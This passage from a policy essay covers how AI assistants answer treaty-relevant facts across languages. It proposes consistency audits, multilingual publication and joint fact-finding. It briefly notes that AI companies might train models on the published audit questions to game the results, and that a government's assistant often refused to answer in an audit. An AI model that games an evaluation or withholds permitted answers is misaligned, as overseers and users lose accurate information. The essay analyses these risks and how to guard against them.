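6. Graders who don't know the original language or the profile record the facts in each translated answer.
7. The laboratory publishes the share of matching answers and repeats the audit after major model updates.

At two minutes per answer, the grading would take 80 hours, which is very little compared with surveying fish at sea.

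The share of matching answers depends partly on chance, because even the same user can get two different answers to the same question. Suppose a question has one right answer and one common wrong answer. If assistants are right with probability a in Spanish and b in Arabic, a Spanish answer matches an Arabic one with probability ab + (1 − a)(1 − b). If a is 95 per cent and b is 60 per cent, this probability is 59 per cent. Two Spanish answers would match each other 90.5 per cent of the time and two Arabic answers 52 per cent, for an average of about 71 per cent. The difference of roughly 12 points is due to language.

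In this simple case, that difference equals (a − b)². If accuracy is 10 points lower in one language, matching across languages is only one point lower than matching within them. The laboratory should therefore publish accuracy in each language as well. This would also show when assistants agree on a wrong answer.

Such an audit could show which facts differ, and whether the cause is the language, the user's profile or the assistant. Companies and treaty staff could then correct the cause. The published results would also give each government some reason to expect that the other side received the same answer.

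The audit would not show whether officials ask assistants about fish or believe the answers. It would also miss a ministry's private system, and its scripted questions would not reproduce the kind of long argument that Bisbee and colleagues studied. Twenty questions are also too few to draw firm conclusions about other facts. If 16 of 20 answers matched, the match rate across a larger set of similar questions could plausibly be anywhere from 60 to 90 per cent. The small sample matters less if the twenty questions cover every figure the treaty relies on.

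Companies might also train their models on the published questions and improve nothing else, so the laboratory should keep some questions secret and replace others each time. More fundamentally, the audit needs an agreed report to start from. It could do little about a disputed airstrike from last week, the kind of event where assistants' answers are most likely to cause trouble.

### What treaty bodies can publish and settle

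Treaty bodies can also make their findings easier for assistants to use by publishing them in several languages at once. When a body publishes in one language and translates later, assistants may make mistakes like those Suzgun and colleagues found in Hindi, where systems relied on English pages. The UN's AI panel runs this risk because its full report is available only in English and French.

The body that publishes an assessment should ideally release it in all the parties' languages at the same time. It could give each important figure its own web page, with the unit, definition, date and source, so that AI assistants can easily find and cite it. It should also let AI companies collect its pages for training, which some independent broadcasters have blocked them from doing.

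This may work, since state media articles shifted models' answers in Li and colleagues' test. But the test didn't include pages from a treaty body, and an assistant might find a government newspaper first. Translators also have to be paid, and governments may fight over the wording. Small differences between versions can matter for decades, as with Resolution 242.

Publication doesn't help much if one government distrusts the publisher. Joint fact-finding can help more, because experts from both sides examine the evidence together, much as delegates to the law of the sea talks tested their proposals on a shared cost model. For the airstrike, Israel and Egypt could each appoint two investigators, and those four would choose a fifth. They could compare hospital records, burial records and names of the missing, then publish a count and explain whom it includes. This could take months, and one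 government might refuse access or reject the result.

Baselines are simpler because negotiators can write the figures into the treaty. Spain and Morocco could list the tonnage each country caught in the baseline year instead of naming only the year. This takes almost no extra work once they agree on the numbers, but it can preserve a mistake, so the treaty needs a procedure for correcting the figures.

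Egypt and Israel used shared monitoring under their 1975 agreement on Sinai. American civilians ran watch stations near two mountain passes and reported military movements to both governments and to the UN force there. Each side also had its own surveillance station. The monitoring network for the 1996 nuclear test ban treaty, which has not yet entered into force, gives all member states the same data but leaves them to judge whether an explosion was nuclear. Such systems are expensive, and governments can still interpret the same readings differently.

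Joint investigations, written baselines and shared monitoring can all work even if members of the public get different answers from their assistants, because officials receive the resulting figures directly and have agreed to use them. *Prosocial Media* (Weyl, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) recalls a darker version of this arrangement from Neal Stephenson's novel *The Diamond Age*, in which the poor get personalised news and lose their ability to act together, while the powerful all read the same newspaper.

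Public disagreement about the death toll could still hold up payment later. Suppose Israel agrees to pay $100,000 for each person killed and leaves the count to a commission. If Israelis believe that 73 people died, they expect to pay $7.3 million. If the commission counts 100, the bill is $10 million, and the government has to defend paying over a third more than the public expected. The agreed procedure settles how much Israel owes, but its parliament might refuse to release the money. A cap on the total would reduce this risk, though Egypt would want something in return.

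### The danger of an approved answer

If these remedies work, a mistake in the official record could spread further. In March 2020 the World Health Organization told the public as fact that COVID-19 was not airborne. It later accepted that the virus spreads through the air. Assistants that repeated the first answer in every language would have passed a consistency audit perfectly, even though the answer was wrong.

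Governments can also use the language of fact-checking to protect themselves. Asmolov describes War on Fakes, a Russian state-backed project that endorses claims supporting the official account and dismisses others as manipulation. Another project, Coronafake, had people collect news reports that contradicted the government's account of the pandemic, including its casualty figures. In Iran, fact-checkers associated with the regime used AI-altered pictures of protests to argue that the protests were staged. A rule that assistants must follow official sources could give such projects more power.

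Anthropic wants Claude to follow the evidence even when it conflicts with "official scientific or government bodies". Anthropic also worries that assistants could make people's views too similar. A treaty body should therefore not expect Claude always to present the body's figures as true.

The parties to a treaty need to accept the same figure, but they don't have to agree that it is correct. For example, an assistant could answer that Israel and Egypt use a toll of 100 to calculate compensation, and add that hospital records suggest between 85 and 110. Officials would know which number the agreement uses, and anyone could still argue that it was wrong.

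Another safeguard is to show the range of expert views. Asmolov proposes answers in layers that separate verified facts from contested interpretations and the assumptions behind them. For the airstrike, the first layer might give the time, the place and the number of identified dead. The second could explain why the two governments disagree about how many of the dead were fighters, and the third could set out whom each government counts as a fighter. Asmolov considers the idea largely untested, but points to existing tools with some of the necessary features, such as Polis, which maps where groups agree and disagree.

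Weyl and colleagues suggest a related idea for social media, labelling posts with the communities that widely accept them or disagree about them, so that people know what others accept as well as what they themselves have read. An assistant could similarly tell a negotiator that both governments accept a figure, which would be more useful than a general claim that it is reliable. But a government could easily manipulate such a label by publicly rejecting a figure that its own experts accept.

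Showing several views can also create doubt where there is little, as some Western assistants' answers did in Samokhodskyi's audit. Assistants should give more weight to better-supported views. Numbers would help to show the difference, because two officials may understand "I think" differently but are less likely to disagree about what "85 to 110" means. In its 2025 rules, OpenAI told models to express uncertainty in ordinary words and avoid percentages unless a user or developer asked for them, but it allowed ranges for uncertain quantities.

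Giving an honest range of estimates can make cooperation harder, as it did in Barrett and Dannenberg's climate experiment. Hiding the range would be a bad solution, because people who found out would trust the next figure less. Negotiators can instead choose a working figure within the range and agree when to revise it.

### Whether rival governments would accept a common standard

Rival governments are unlikely to agree on a general standard for truthful assistants. Asmolov reports that in 2024 and 2025 the BRICS group, which includes Russia, China, India and Brazil, called for national AI models to counter Western dominance. He also reports that Russia has begun drafting a ban on Western models such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude.

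Russia also sponsors its own Global Fact-Checking Network. The head of TASS, a Russian state news agency, says the network uses AI to identify false information. Asmolov treats this as a sign of what Russia wants to build rather than evidence that the system works. He also cites journalists' reports that Chinese models restrict discussion of Russian politics, while Russian models censor topics related to China. Russia and China might therefore find it easier to agree on what their assistants should avoid than to agree with Western governments on what assistants should answer.

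A narrower standard would have a better chance of being adopted. Two governments could require assistants in their countries to quote a treaty's text and published figures accurately, and to name the source. Neither government would have to endorse the figures as true, and the rule would not apply to other subjects. Russia could let Alice quote a fishing quota correctly without allowing truthful answers about Bucha. An outside laboratory could check compliance by asking the assistants the same twenty questions every few months.

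Governments would probably want a say in choosing the laboratory and the questions. As with Meyer's scientific bodies, this control could make the results easier to accept, but it would also let a reluctant government remove an awkward question. Publishing the rejected questions would at least make this visible.

Governments that already wanted the treaty to work would be the most willing to accept such a rule, and their negotiators could easily look up the figures. The rule would help legislators, journalists and junior officials who might never open the treaty more than it would help negotiators. A government that wanted to undermine the agreement could have its assistants refuse to answer, as Alice often did in Samokhodskyi's audit, but it could not use them to stop inspectors from sending their report to the other side.
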